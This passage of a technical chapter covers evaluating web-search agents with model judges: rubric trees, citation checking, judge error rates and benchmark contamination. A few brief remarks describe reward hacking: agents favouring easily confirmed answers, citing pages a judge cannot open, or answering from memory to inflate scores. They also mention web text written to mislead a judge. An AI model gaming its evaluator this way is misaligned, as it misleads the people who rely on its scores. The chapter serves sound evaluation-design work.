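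A judge that learns alongside the agent could drift toward approving whatever the agent produces. *SearchMaster* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes questions and answers them, while a frozen copy of the original model judges the answers. Freezing the judge keeps the standard fixed, but also prevents the judge from improving as the agent does. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a related danger, reward hacking, in which a verifier gives high scores for features that merely tend to accompany correct answers. A search agent trained on such scores could learn to prefer answers that are easy to confirm, such as a famous person with a long Wikipedia page, over the obscure person the question describes.

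## Judging long answers with rubrics and citations

To score a long answer, a judge first has to break it up. Suppose someone asks a search agent for five pieces of furniture within a budget, with a price and a link for each. The answer contains five products, five prices, five links and a total, and any of them can be wrong. A judge can handle it in five steps:

1. Write the criteria that the whole answer and each item must meet.
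2. Extract the claims from the answer, each with its links.
3. Open the linked pages.
4. Rule on each criterion.
5. Combine the rulings into a score.

*Mind2Web 2* and *LongSearchEval* both work this way. *Mind2Web 2* has a separate, hand-checked script for every task, while *LongSearchEval* uses one general judge for all its tasks.

### A tree of criteria

Of the 130 tasks in *Mind2Web 2*, 57 have answers that change over time. The team can't store a correct answer to these, but it knows in advance what a good answer must contain. Each task therefore has a tree-shaped rubric. The top node stands for the whole task, and the nodes below it for smaller and smaller parts. Each leaf, or bottom node, is a yes/no question, such as whether a product page shows the price the agent gave. The average tree has 50 nodes, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603 nodes.

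A leaf scores 1 or 0. A program then works out the score of every other node from the nodes directly below it, its children. A parent fails if any of its critical children fails, while non-critical children allow partial credit. For a node v, the score s(v) is:

```
s(v) = 0                                     if any critical child scores below 1
s(v) = average of the non-critical children  if every critical child scores 1

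and there are non-critical children
s(v) = 1                                     if all children are critical

and all of them score 1
```

The program starts at the leaves and applies the formula level by level until it reaches the top. Here is a simplified tree for the furniture task, with invented rulings:

```
Furniture list                                 0.6
|-- Total is within the budget (critical)      1
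|-- Wardrobe                                   1
|   |-- Product is a wardrobe (critical)       1
|   |-- Page shows the stated price (critical) 1
|-- Desk                                       0
|   |-- Product is a desk (critical)           1
|   |-- Page shows the stated price (critical) 0
|-- Bed                                        1
|-- Chair                                      1
|-- Lamp (missing from the answer)             0
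```

The desk's page shows a different price from the one in the answer. Matching the price is a critical criterion, so the desk scores 0 even though the agent did find a desk. The list scores (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.6. The budget node is not part of this average, but if the total were over budget, the whole list would score 0, however good the individual choices were. For one shopping task with a budget of $200 to $600, OpenAI's Operator returned a list that cost $1,277.97.

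If a critical node scores below 1, its parent scores 0, even if the critical node earned 0.9 from its own children.

Some nodes are also sequential, which means the program checks their children in order and stops at the first failure. One task asks for the commit (a saved change to a program's code) that added the LLaVA model to a Hugging Face library, and then for its authors. If the agent names the wrong commit, the program stops there, because checking the authors would be pointless.

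The team gives partial credit only where a partial result would be useful. Finding three suitable pieces of furniture out of five earns partial credit, but finding a wardrobe that meets three of four requirements earns none. Where a link can reasonably be expected, the criterion that the linked page supports the claim is always critical, so a correct price without a link fails.

A system's partial completion is its average score at the top node, and its success rate is the share of tasks on which it scores 1. OpenAI's Deep Research did best in 2025, with a partial completion of 0.54 and a success rate of 28%. On a subset of 30 tasks, people reached 0.79 and 54%.

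### How the scripted judges work

*Mind2Web 2* calls its judges agents, but each one is a Python script for a single task. Unlike a judge in a free ReAct loop, the script runs through its questions in a fixed order and skips any that an earlier failure has made pointless.

The scripts use OpenAI's o4-mini in two roles. As the Extractor, it picks out names, prices and links from the answer and returns an empty value for anything missing. It is told not to add or guess links. As the Verifier, it checks one claim at a time. It makes simple comparisons, such as whether two names match, without looking at a page. For a claim with a link, it receives the page's text and a screenshot and decides whether they support the claim.

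In the LLaVA task, the Extractor looks for the commit's ID, date, links and authors. The Verifier compares the ID with a stored value, 44b5506, and checks that the linked page shows it. In the script, the Verifier must also accept "2023-12-07" for "Dec 7, 2023" and "Arthur" for "Arthur Zucker". Without such allowances, the judge could reject correct answers because of their format.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted each script, fixed the errors that appeared when the script ran, then reviewed its work against a checklist. People inspected every script and tested it on answers from six search systems. Creating the tasks and scripts took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task.

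To test the judges, the team asked an evaluator who knew the tasks but hadn't worked on the scripts to grade 720 leaves from 15 tasks. The evaluator disagreed with the scripts on 35 of them. An experienced developer of the judges reviewed the disagreements and, after talking to the evaluator, attributed 27 to the evaluator's mistakes. In one other case, the agent had cited two sources that gave different years. The scripts were wrong in the remaining seven. In three of these, the Verifier had misjudged the claim, and in the other four, the evidence was in a collapsed part of the page that the program had not captured.

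The team therefore reports that 99.03% of the scripts' rulings were correct. Before the review, the evaluator and the scripts agreed on 95.1%. Nobody re-examined the leaves on which they agreed, so any mistakes they shared don't appear in the 99.03% figure.

### One judge for every task

Liu and colleagues ran 16 models as ReAct agents on 100 tasks, 46 of them from *Mind2Web 2*. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the question and writes a rubric, without needing a script. The rubric specifies how many items the answer needs, what conditions each must meet, and how to divide the answer into groups. A group is usually one item with its details and links, such as a conference venue with its capacity and price.

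For each group, the judge opens only the pages that the agent cited and gives one of three verdicts:

- **Correct:** At least one page opened, and the cited pages together support every condition.
- **Unverifiable:** The group has links, but none of the pages opened because of an access problem such as a timeout or a block on automated visitors.
- **Incorrect:** Anything else, including a missing or invented link, an irrelevant page, or a condition the item doesn't meet.

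A missing detail makes a group incorrect even if its pages won't open, because the judge can see the problem in the answer itself.

The judge never searches for other sources, so, like any citation checker, it measures whether the agent's own sources support the answer, not whether the answer is true.

Liu and colleagues calculate three scores from the verdicts. N is the number of groups the task requires, M is the number the agent returned, C is the number of correct groups, and U is the number of unverifiable ones:

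answer score = 100 × min(C, N) / N

upper score = 100 × min(C + U, N) / N

answer precision = 100 × C / M

Suppose a task asks for at least five venues and the agent returns six. Three are correct, two are incorrect and one is unverifiable. The answer score is 60, the upper score is 80, and the precision is 50%.

These formulas are for tasks that ask for a minimum number of items, but the judge's rubrics set a minimum in only 164 of the 1,600 runs. In 1,294 runs, the rubric required an exact number, and the answer and upper scores divide by the larger of N and M. Returning six venues when the user wanted exactly five would lower the answer score from 60 to 50. In the other 142 runs, these two scores divide by M, so an agent scores 100 if it returns only one item, and that item is correct, however many it leaves out.

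GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest answer score, 68.8, followed by GPT-6 Luna Pro with 65.9. The 95% range for the difference between them runs from −5.7 to 12.0 points, so either model could be better. GLM-4.7-Flash had the lowest score, 32.9.

To check the judge, a reviewer labeled 946 groups from 200 answers without seeing its verdicts.

| Judge's verdict | Reviewer: correct | Reviewer: incorrect | Reviewer: unverifiable |
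|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 475 | 21 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 22 | 373 | 1 |
| Unverifiable | 1 | 5 | 46 |

The judge and the reviewer agreed on 894 groups, or 94.50%. The judge was about as likely to be too lenient as too strict, so its average answer score was less than one point higher than the reviewer's. Their scores for individual answers differed by 4.9 points on average. A second reviewer agreed with the first on 93.02% of a set of 172 groups, so the judge agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. The reviewers kept the judge's division of the answers into groups, so these figures don't cover mistakes in that division.

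### Tracing a wrong answer back through the search

A builder can't tell from a low score what to fix, so in a second stage Liu and colleagues look for the rounds of the trajectory that relate to each incorrect group. A program first skips rounds with nothing to judge, such as empty ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max then read each remaining round separately, along with the question, the rubric, the final answer and the verdicts. Each model decides whether the round contains anything that fails a criterion and, if so, which groups in the answer it relates to. When the models disagree, Qwen3.7-Max also makes the final decision.

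Liu and colleagues call the flagged rounds failure nodes. They found 6,545 among 42,658 rounds and linked 3,664 of them to an incorrect group. About a third of the incorrect groups had no linked round. People reviewed 317 links and confirmed that the round and the group shared something specific, such as a product, a price or a web address, in 311 of them.

However, the linked round may not be where the agent went wrong. In one run, Qwen3.6-Flash opened a page that listed one version of a computer chip at $3.09 an hour and the 80-gigabyte version at $3.18. The final answer gave $3.09 for the 80-gigabyte version. The page was right and opening it was sensible. The agent mixed up the prices afterwards, but the method links the answer to the round that showed the page.

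In a separate review, people read all 2,642 rounds of 100 runs and looked for places where the agent had explicitly misread something or committed to a wrong conclusion. They found none, while the automatic method had flagged 349 rounds. The two models are told which groups turned out to be wrong, so they may flag an unsuitable candidate that the agent was only considering. Some of the real mistakes probably arose when the agent wrote its final answer, which doesn't count as a round. Others may have arisen when the agent settled on something without saying so.

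The same caution applies to the earliest linked round. Among the 850 runs with at least one link, the median earliest linked round was round 6. Related material therefore usually appeared early, but the mistakes may have come later. Someone debugging an agent can start at the linked round, compare it with the final answer, and read forward to find the mistake.

### Finding the right criteria

Unlike the furniture task, a broad question about a war or a medical treatment doesn't state most of the criteria for a good answer, so someone has to decide which facts the answer should include. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) calls these facts nuggets and describes three problems with collecting them. A model that reads a whole long page may miss facts or record them inaccurately. An earlier method had the model read short passages instead and update a list of fixed length, but new facts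 could displace important older ones. And if the list doesn't record where each fact came from, the judge can't use it to check citations.

Xu and colleagues worked with 84 questions from Bing's search logs and a fixed collection of about 11 million web pages, in which passages relevant to each question already had labels. They collected the nuggets as follows:

1. Group the relevant passages by page, and have a model extract the nuggets from each group. Every nugget then has a known source.
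2. Use a clustering program to find similar nuggets from different pages.
3. Have the model merge each cluster into one nugget that keeps all its source pages.
4. Label each nugget "vital" if a report must include it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

The number of nuggets can vary from question to question, and the researchers shortened only the longest lists.

The judge splits a report at its citations, so each block of text ends with the links that should support it. It then decides whether the text fully supports each nugget (1 point), partly supports it (0.5) or doesn't support it (0). Okay nuggets count half as much as vital ones:

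completeness = (vital points + 0.5 × okay points) / (vital nuggets + 0.5 × okay nuggets)

Okay nuggets count half as much as vital ones, so a report that earns 2.5 of 4 vital points and 2 of 4 okay points has a completeness of (2.5 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 58%.

The nuggets' source pages can also be used to score citations. For each block, citation recall is the share of those source pages that the block cites, and citation precision is the share of the block's citations that are among those pages. None of the models tested, all small open ones from 2025 or earlier, scored above 15% for recall or 17% for precision. The scoring method may partly explain these low scores, because a block gets no credit for citing a page that states the same fact but isn't among the nugget's sources.

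An agent can score well on completeness by answering from memory instead of searching. For some models, more than half of the completeness score came from runs in which the agent retrieved no relevant pages. The citation scores help reveal this.

A nugget list made this way can include only what is in the labeled pages. The open web has no such labels, so a judge there can have an agent research the criteria first, as DREAM does.

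### Who writes the criteria

Models judge answers much better with rubrics that people wrote than with rubrics they write themselves. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models picked the answer that people preferred in 1,147 pairs. The table shows the results.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
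| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had chosen hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

The models' rubrics missed much of what people thought important. Five methods of generating them recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched no human ones. Generating more rubrics for each question didn't help.

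One question asked how much 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required an answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. A rubric for a search task could fail in the same way if it required the price of a product no longer sold, because it would reward an agent for inventing one.

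Even with human rubrics, the judges in the table were wrong at least 15% of the time. In one case, a judge noted that an answer failed a required condition, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. *Mind2Web 2* prevents this by having the model judge one criterion at a time and a program combine the results with a scoring formula.

The questions in *RubricBench* cover chat, coding, science and safety, not deep search. *RubricRAG* (2026) includes research questions and reports a similar weakness in generated rubrics, which may capture the general intent but miss the finer criteria found in human-written ones. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions made the rubrics it generated more like human-written ones.

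Correcting a model's draft takes people less work than writing from scratch, but they may accept the draft's priorities and overlook what it left out. To reduce this risk, people both wrote and reviewed all 2,593 criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (2025). The risk is greater for the *Mind2Web 2* scripts, which started as drafts by Claude, although the evaluator agreed with all 15 rubrics in the human check.

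*FinResearchBench II* (2026) had models propose a large pool of criteria for 104 financial questions, then kept those that gave consistent results and distinguished strong reports from weak ones. People checked only a sample of the models' evaluations. The final criteria clearly separated ten commercial research systems, but filtering can't add an important criterion that no model proposed.

Every agent should be graded with the same rubric on a given task. Liu and colleagues had their judge write a new rubric for each run, so each task has 16 rubrics. All 16 required the same number of items for 87 of the 100 tasks, but they had the same number of conditions for only one task. Some of this variation is harmless, since one rubric may split a condition that another keeps whole. But some agents may have been graded more strictly than others on the same task. The researchers didn't rescore the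 answers with a single rubric per task, so nobody knows how much this affected the results. A builder can avoid the problem by generating each task's rubric once, checking it and saving it.

### One script per task or a general judge

A general judge takes far less work to set up. Liu and colleagues' judge can assess answers to a new question immediately, at about $0.42 per answer for the first stage and another $0.28 for tracing errors. A script that takes hours to write and check makes sense for a benchmark that many people will use, but not for a question asked once.

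The scripts' 99.03% accuracy in *Mind2Web 2* is not directly comparable with the 94.50% in *LongSearchEval*, because a ruling in *Mind2Web 2* covers one leaf, while a verdict in *LongSearchEval* covers a whole group, which may have to meet several conditions. If a group needed six rulings, each with a 99.03% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all six would be right only about 94% of the time. This suggests that much of the gap could come from how much each judgment covers.

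A still more general judge can check citations without knowing the question. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program to split a report into sentences and match them to links. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that lack their own link. The judge then checks separately whether the link works, whether the page is about the same topic, and whether the page supports the facts in the sentence.

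| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A judge that checked only links and topics would find little wrong with any of these reports. The low scores for facts may partly come from the method, since the program can treat a link as support for one sentence when the model meant it only for the next sentence. But the same program processed every report, so this can't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5 mini.

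Support for the facts also fell as agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the score for factual support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and matched the topic. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which page said what as the number of pages grows. Checking a few short searches may therefore overstate the quality of an agent's citations in long reports.

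Like other citation checkers, this judge needs a rubric alongside it to catch missing information.

### When a claim can't be verified

A claim may fail a check because it is false, the cited page doesn't mention it, or the page won't open. The three judges treat these cases differently.

| What the judge finds | *Mind2Web 2* | Liu and colleagues | Onweller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page contradicts the claim | Not supported | Incorrect | 0 |
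| The page doesn't mention it | Not supported | Incorrect | 0 |
| The link is invented | Not supported | Incorrect | 0 |
| Every page is blocked or times out | Not supported | Unverifiable | 0 |
| Two cited pages disagree | One supporting page is enough | Judge weighs all the cited text | Scores each link separately |

All three treat contradicted and unmentioned claims alike. As with a verifier's confidence score, a builder should have the judge record the two separately, even if both score 0.

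According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), between 5% and 18% of the links that models cited did not work, and between 3% and 13% were invented. Some models' broken links were all invented, while other models also cited pages that had once existed. An agent can also get a link wrong after visiting the right page. In *Mind2Web 2*, Operator found the correct page about a fellowship but gave an address that differed from the real one by a few words.

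Sometimes the judge, not the agent, causes a failure. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes failures caused by timeouts and by limits on how many pages a program may request. In one case, the judge's software treated an ordinary journal reference as a web address and reported an error when it couldn't open it. If such failures counted against the agent, its score would depend on the judge's software and internet connection.

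Counting unverifiable groups as correct can change a ranking. The answer score gives these groups no credit, so an unreachable page lowers it even though the verdict isn't "incorrect". The upper score counts them as correct. In Liu and colleagues' results, Nemotron 3 Ultra leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 43.4 to 38.5 on the answer score, but Gemini leads by 50.2 to 48.5 on the upper score because 11% of its groups were unverifiable, compared with 5% of Nemotron's.

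DREAM's factuality score leaves out unverifiable claims, so an agent could raise its score by citing pages that the judge can't open, and training might teach it to do so. It is safer to keep these claims in the total and report both a lower and an upper score.

A builder can also reduce the number of unverifiable claims. *Mind2Web 2* saves the cited pages before the evaluation begins, which also preserves prices and other details that may soon change. If a site blocks the program, a person opens the page and replaces the failed copy. Agents can also check their own links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that giving them a tool for this cut the share of broken links to less than 1%, although a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

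## Testing a judge before relying on it

A judge's explanation can sound convincing even when its verdict is wrong, so a builder has to measure how often the judge makes mistakes. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Test | What the builder does | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Has people label a sample of answers without seeing the verdicts | How often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones | Mistakes that people make too |
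| Planted errors | Adds a known error to a sound answer and judges both versions | Which kinds of error the judge notices | Mistakes that agents make but nobody thought to plant |
| Repeated runs | Judges the same answers several times | How much the verdicts vary by chance | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
| Change of model | Runs a different model with the same instructions | Whether a score or ranking depends on the judge model | Mistakes that both models make |
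| Change of search engine | Keeps the model and replaces its search tool | Whether a verdict depends on which pages come up | Mistakes that many pages repeat |

### Agreement with people

A judge's rate of agreement with people can mislead when most answers are right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all of them agrees with people 90% of the time but catches none of the ten wrong ones. A builder therefore needs both the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of right answers it rejects.

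*StructAgent* (2026) used a judge based on Qwen3.5-27B to decide whether agents had completed 150 website tasks. The judge agreed with people on 129 of them (86%), accepted 7 runs that people had marked as failures, and rejected 14 that people had marked as successes. These errors partly cancel out, so the agents' success rate according to the judge was only 4.7 percentage points too low. That may be accurate enough to compare two agents whose scores are far apart, but about one verdict in seven was wrong, which matters to anyone who acts on individual verdicts.

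The paper lists the errors as 4.7% and 9.3%, but these are shares of all 150 runs. The false-acceptance rate is the 7 wrongly accepted runs divided by the number of runs that people judged to be failures. It would be 14% if people judged 50 runs to be failures and 7% if they judged 100 to be failures.

Many labels can also come from few cases. The 99.03% figure in *Mind2Web 2* is based on 720 rulings on two answers to each of 15 tasks, all labeled by one person. A script that misreads one page may get several leaves of the same tree wrong, so these rulings are weaker evidence about the other 115 tasks than the same number spread over the whole benchmark.

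### Planting one failure at a time

People's labels take a long time to collect and often don't show which fault the judge overlooked. Planting a known error does show this, as in DREAM's controlled tests. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a larger test, REFLECT, with 472 pairs. Each pair contains a research agent's run or report and a copy in which a language model planted one failure. The failure is in the reasoning in 140 pairs, in tool use in 132, and in the final report in 200.

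The failures are small and meant to look natural. In one run about dark matter, the agent covered one experiment and then searched for another, but in the copy it searched for the first one again. In a report on selenium in crops, the copy has "selenite" where the original had "selenate". Two annotators with graduate-level expertise checked that each copy contained the intended failure, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major fault. Their agreement score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Any other flaws in the originals are also in the copies.

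Fourteen models judged the two versions separately. A judge was right only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of six models got right.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | **45.7** | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | **54.5** | **47.5** |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
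| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

The bold figures are the best among all fourteen models. No model was best at everything, and some gaps are tiny. On tool use, GPT-5.3-Codex beat Claude Opus 4.7 by only two pairs.

A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that guessed would be right less than half the time. If it gave random scores and tied on 60% of the pairs, it would be right on only 20%. Ties are likely because the judge rates a long run from 1 to 5 on a few qualities, and the two versions differ in only one place. Qwen3-32B didn't score the original higher in any of the 140 reasoning pairs, presumably because it nearly always gave both versions the same score.

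GPT-OSS-120B's 45.7% accuracy can't be compared directly with a coin toss, because the remaining pairs could be ties or pairs where it scored the flawed version higher. If most were ties, the model misses small faults but seldom scores the flawed version higher. If it scored the flawed version higher in most of them, its scores are misleading. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, so a test like this should count ties separately.

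A tie can also be reasonable. One planted failure changes "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations, and a careful person might give both versions 4 out of 5. The wrong selenium compound is a more serious error, but the test counts both errors equally.

### Judging one step at a time

Judges did much better when they scored only the edited step or passage instead of the whole run or report. The table compares the two approaches for the reasoning and report pairs, with a rubric in both cases.

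| Judge | Whole run | Edited step | Whole report | Edited passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |

A builder should expect smaller gains in practice, because here the judge is given the run up to the edited step and then the step itself, so it no longer has to find the failure. In a real run, nobody knows where the failure is, so the judge has to score every step and may mark down some sound ones. Judges given the whole run were also better at catching reports that drifted off topic and agents that summarized their results without noticing what was missing, because those faults only show up in context.

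Rubrics helped every judge tested on reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 56.9% of the edited passages with a rubric and 23.2% without one. Some of that gain may come from fewer ties, because an average of several ratings can take more values than one overall score. On the agents' runs, rubrics had mixed effects and sometimes hurt weaker judges.

Judges did best when they saw both versions together and reasoned in writing before choosing, though these set-ups were also among the more expensive. This format suits a choice between two candidate answers, but doesn't help a builder who has only one. When judges had to find the original among four to seven flawed copies, they did worse than on single pairs, especially with whole runs. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since the original must beat every copy, but it is still a reason for caution when using a judge to pick the best of many runs.

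The judges tested in REFLECT could not search. They scored each run or report using only its text and the question, so the results apply to fixed-context judges. A judge that opened the sources might catch a swapped citation or the wrong selenium compound, but these results don't show whether it would.

### Why other judges agreed with people so often

The judges in *Mind2Web 2* and *LongSearchEval* agreed with people on about 95% of rulings. In REFLECT, no judge reached 55% when scoring whole runs or reports. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

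The judges had different evidence and different tasks. A script in *Mind2Web 2* checks one claim at a time against a cited page. A judge in REFLECT reads a whole run or report without looking anything up, and must score it slightly lower for a single fault.

The mix of cases differs too. Ordinary answers contain many claims that are plainly supported or plainly missing, and a judge gets credit for these easy cases. In every REFLECT pair, the judge has to catch an error designed to look plausible. If one ruling in ten involves a subtle error and the judge misses half of those, it can still agree with people 95% of the time. A builder can run both tests on the same judge, using people's labels to estimate its everyday error rates and planted failures to find the kinds of error it misses.

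### Five agentic judges on three benchmarks

In their survey, You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three that reason but don't carry out separate checks. All eight have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge chose between paired responses from RewardBench (2,985 pairs), RM-Bench (1,237) and JudgeBench (620). The benchmarks cover subjects such as chat, safety, mathematics and code.

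| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agentic** | | | |
| TIR-Judge | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| **Not agentic** | | | |
| Think-RM | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| RM-R1 | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
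| RRM | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |

TIR-Judge, which uses tools while it reasons, scored almost ten points higher than every other judge on RM-Bench. The other four agentic judges each scored lower on RM-Bench than all three non-agentic ones. On JudgeBench, two non-agentic judges narrowly beat TIR-Judge.

You et al. attribute this pattern to training. The non-agentic judges had learned to compare finished responses, which is what the benchmarks test. Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent instead ran on the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, so the differences reflect the underlying models as well as how each judge works. You et al. also took some scores from the original papers and produced the missing ones themselves, so the conditions weren't identical.

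A judge also has little reason to look for outside evidence on most of these pairs. It can check a mathematical proof by reading the proof, but it needs a source to check a claim about this month's interest rate. The comparison therefore can't show whether searching helps a judge evaluate deep search.

### A second model can make the same mistakes

A builder might add a second judge and trust verdicts on which the two agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The usual formula for correlated votes shows how much this matters:

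effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Ten judges therefore provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

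A judge that searches can also use the same sources as the agent. If the agent found a page that wrongly dates the Sydney Opera House's World Heritage listing to 2009, a judge using the same search engine may find that page and confirm the mistake. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports that misleading documents made a GPT-5.4 research agent perform worse. The effect persisted with a second agent program and with another type of search engine. Many of the failures depended on how the instructions told the agent to verify information, so better instructions may protect a judge too. Web pages may also contain text written to mislead a judge.

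To test whether a judge shares the agent's mistakes, the builder can collect wrong answers the agent has given, have people confirm the errors, and count how many the judge accepts. Errors planted by an editor are a poor test of this because the agent didn't make them. The builder can then repeat the test with a judge that uses another developer's model and a different search engine. If the new judge accepts fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, it is worth switching.

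### Repeated verdicts on a changing web

Judges that don't search are often fairly consistent. *ModalSearcher* (2026) ran three search agents five times each, then had GPT-4o judge one fixed set of answers five times. The judgments generally varied less than the searches. *TaxoBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that organize research papers. When the models were given the papers, the standard deviation of one main measure over three runs was at most 0.43 points. The results varied more when the models had to find the papers themselves.

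A search-and-judge evaluator has both sources of variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports noticeably different results from sending the same 100 queries to Google twice, about a week apart. Changing the search tool can also change the results. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent's score fell by as much as 8 points when live web search replaced a stored set of relevant documents.

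To separate the two sources of variation, a builder can save every page the judge receives and rerun the judge on those pages. Any remaining variation comes from the model. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends saving the raw search results for replay, and testing all the systems in a comparison within a short period so that they search nearly the same web. Sharing saved pages is harder. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) released its code but not its raw search results and page text, because of search providers' policies and other people's rights in the content.

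Repeating judgments is also expensive. At 18 tool calls per check, the average for GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp, judging 200 answers five times takes 18,000 calls. The calls can't all run at once, because later ones often depend on what earlier ones found. A builder can save money by judging every answer once and rejudging only a random sample.

### Fixed collections and invented worlds

BrowseComp-Plus avoids the problem of a changing web by using a fixed collection of documents. For each question, Chen and colleagues included an average of 6.1 documents with evidence and about 76 distracting ones. To find the distracting documents, they had GPT-4o split the question into about seven simpler ones and collected the Google results for each.

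With the documents fixed, they could change the search engine and nothing else. The choice affected the ranking as well as the scores:

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.54% | 33.01% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.34% | 36.75% |

Claude Sonnet 4 came last with one search engine and first with the other. These gaps are small enough to be chance.

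A builder can use the same collection to test a judge by giving the judge right and wrong answers to the questions and recording which documents it retrieves. If the judge rejects a right answer without having found the evidence, its search failed. If it found the evidence and still rejected the answer, it misread or misused the evidence.

Chen and colleagues' search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, those tokens never contained the answer. The builder should therefore let the judge read further. The document collection was also built around the right answers, so it may have few pages that disprove a particular wrong one.

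Larger collections reduce the risk that the documents are too closely tailored to the questions. *CORE* (2026) uses BrowseComp-Plus questions with a general web collection of about 553 million documents, built independently of the benchmark.

A model searching a fixed collection can still answer from memory. Chen, Shen and colleagues built a simulated search engine that prevents this by inventing the facts. One model writes questions about real companies, athletes and other entities, but sets them in a future later than anything today's models have learned about. Another model writes a list of facts that determines a single answer, and the search engine must never contradict that list. Gemini 3 Pro checked 2,000 of these questions for contradictions and wrong answers, and 1,608 remained.

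A judge can't answer these questions from memory, the facts never go out of date, and the builder knows which fact a wrong answer contradicts. But the search results never contradict the facts, so these questions can't test whether a judge knows which of two conflicting pages to believe.

### Answer keys on the open web

Search agents can find a benchmark's answers online, and so can a judge. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages with the question's wording or source, and pages with both the question and its answer.

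Only the last kind consistently helped Tongyi DeepResearch, the agent they studied most closely. It found such pages for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set. Across the steps where it found one, the share of correct answers rose from 19% before the step to 79% after. The researchers estimate that leaks of all kinds raised benchmark scores by up to 4%.

Frequent leaks don't always inflate a score by much. Gemini Deep Research answered 100 questions from another set, MedQA, and opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% on the 100 questions, but it had scored 97% without web search, so the leaks could not have raised its score much.

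Leaked answers can make a judge's validation worthless. If the judge finds the answer key while being tested on public questions, it will agree with the key almost every time. Its error rate may be far higher on customers' questions, which have no key to find. Blocking the sites that host benchmarks removes some leaks, but exam questions also appear on forums and study sites. New or private questions are safer, and logging every query the judge makes and every page it opens lets the builder check whether a correct verdict came from evidence or from a key.

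### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

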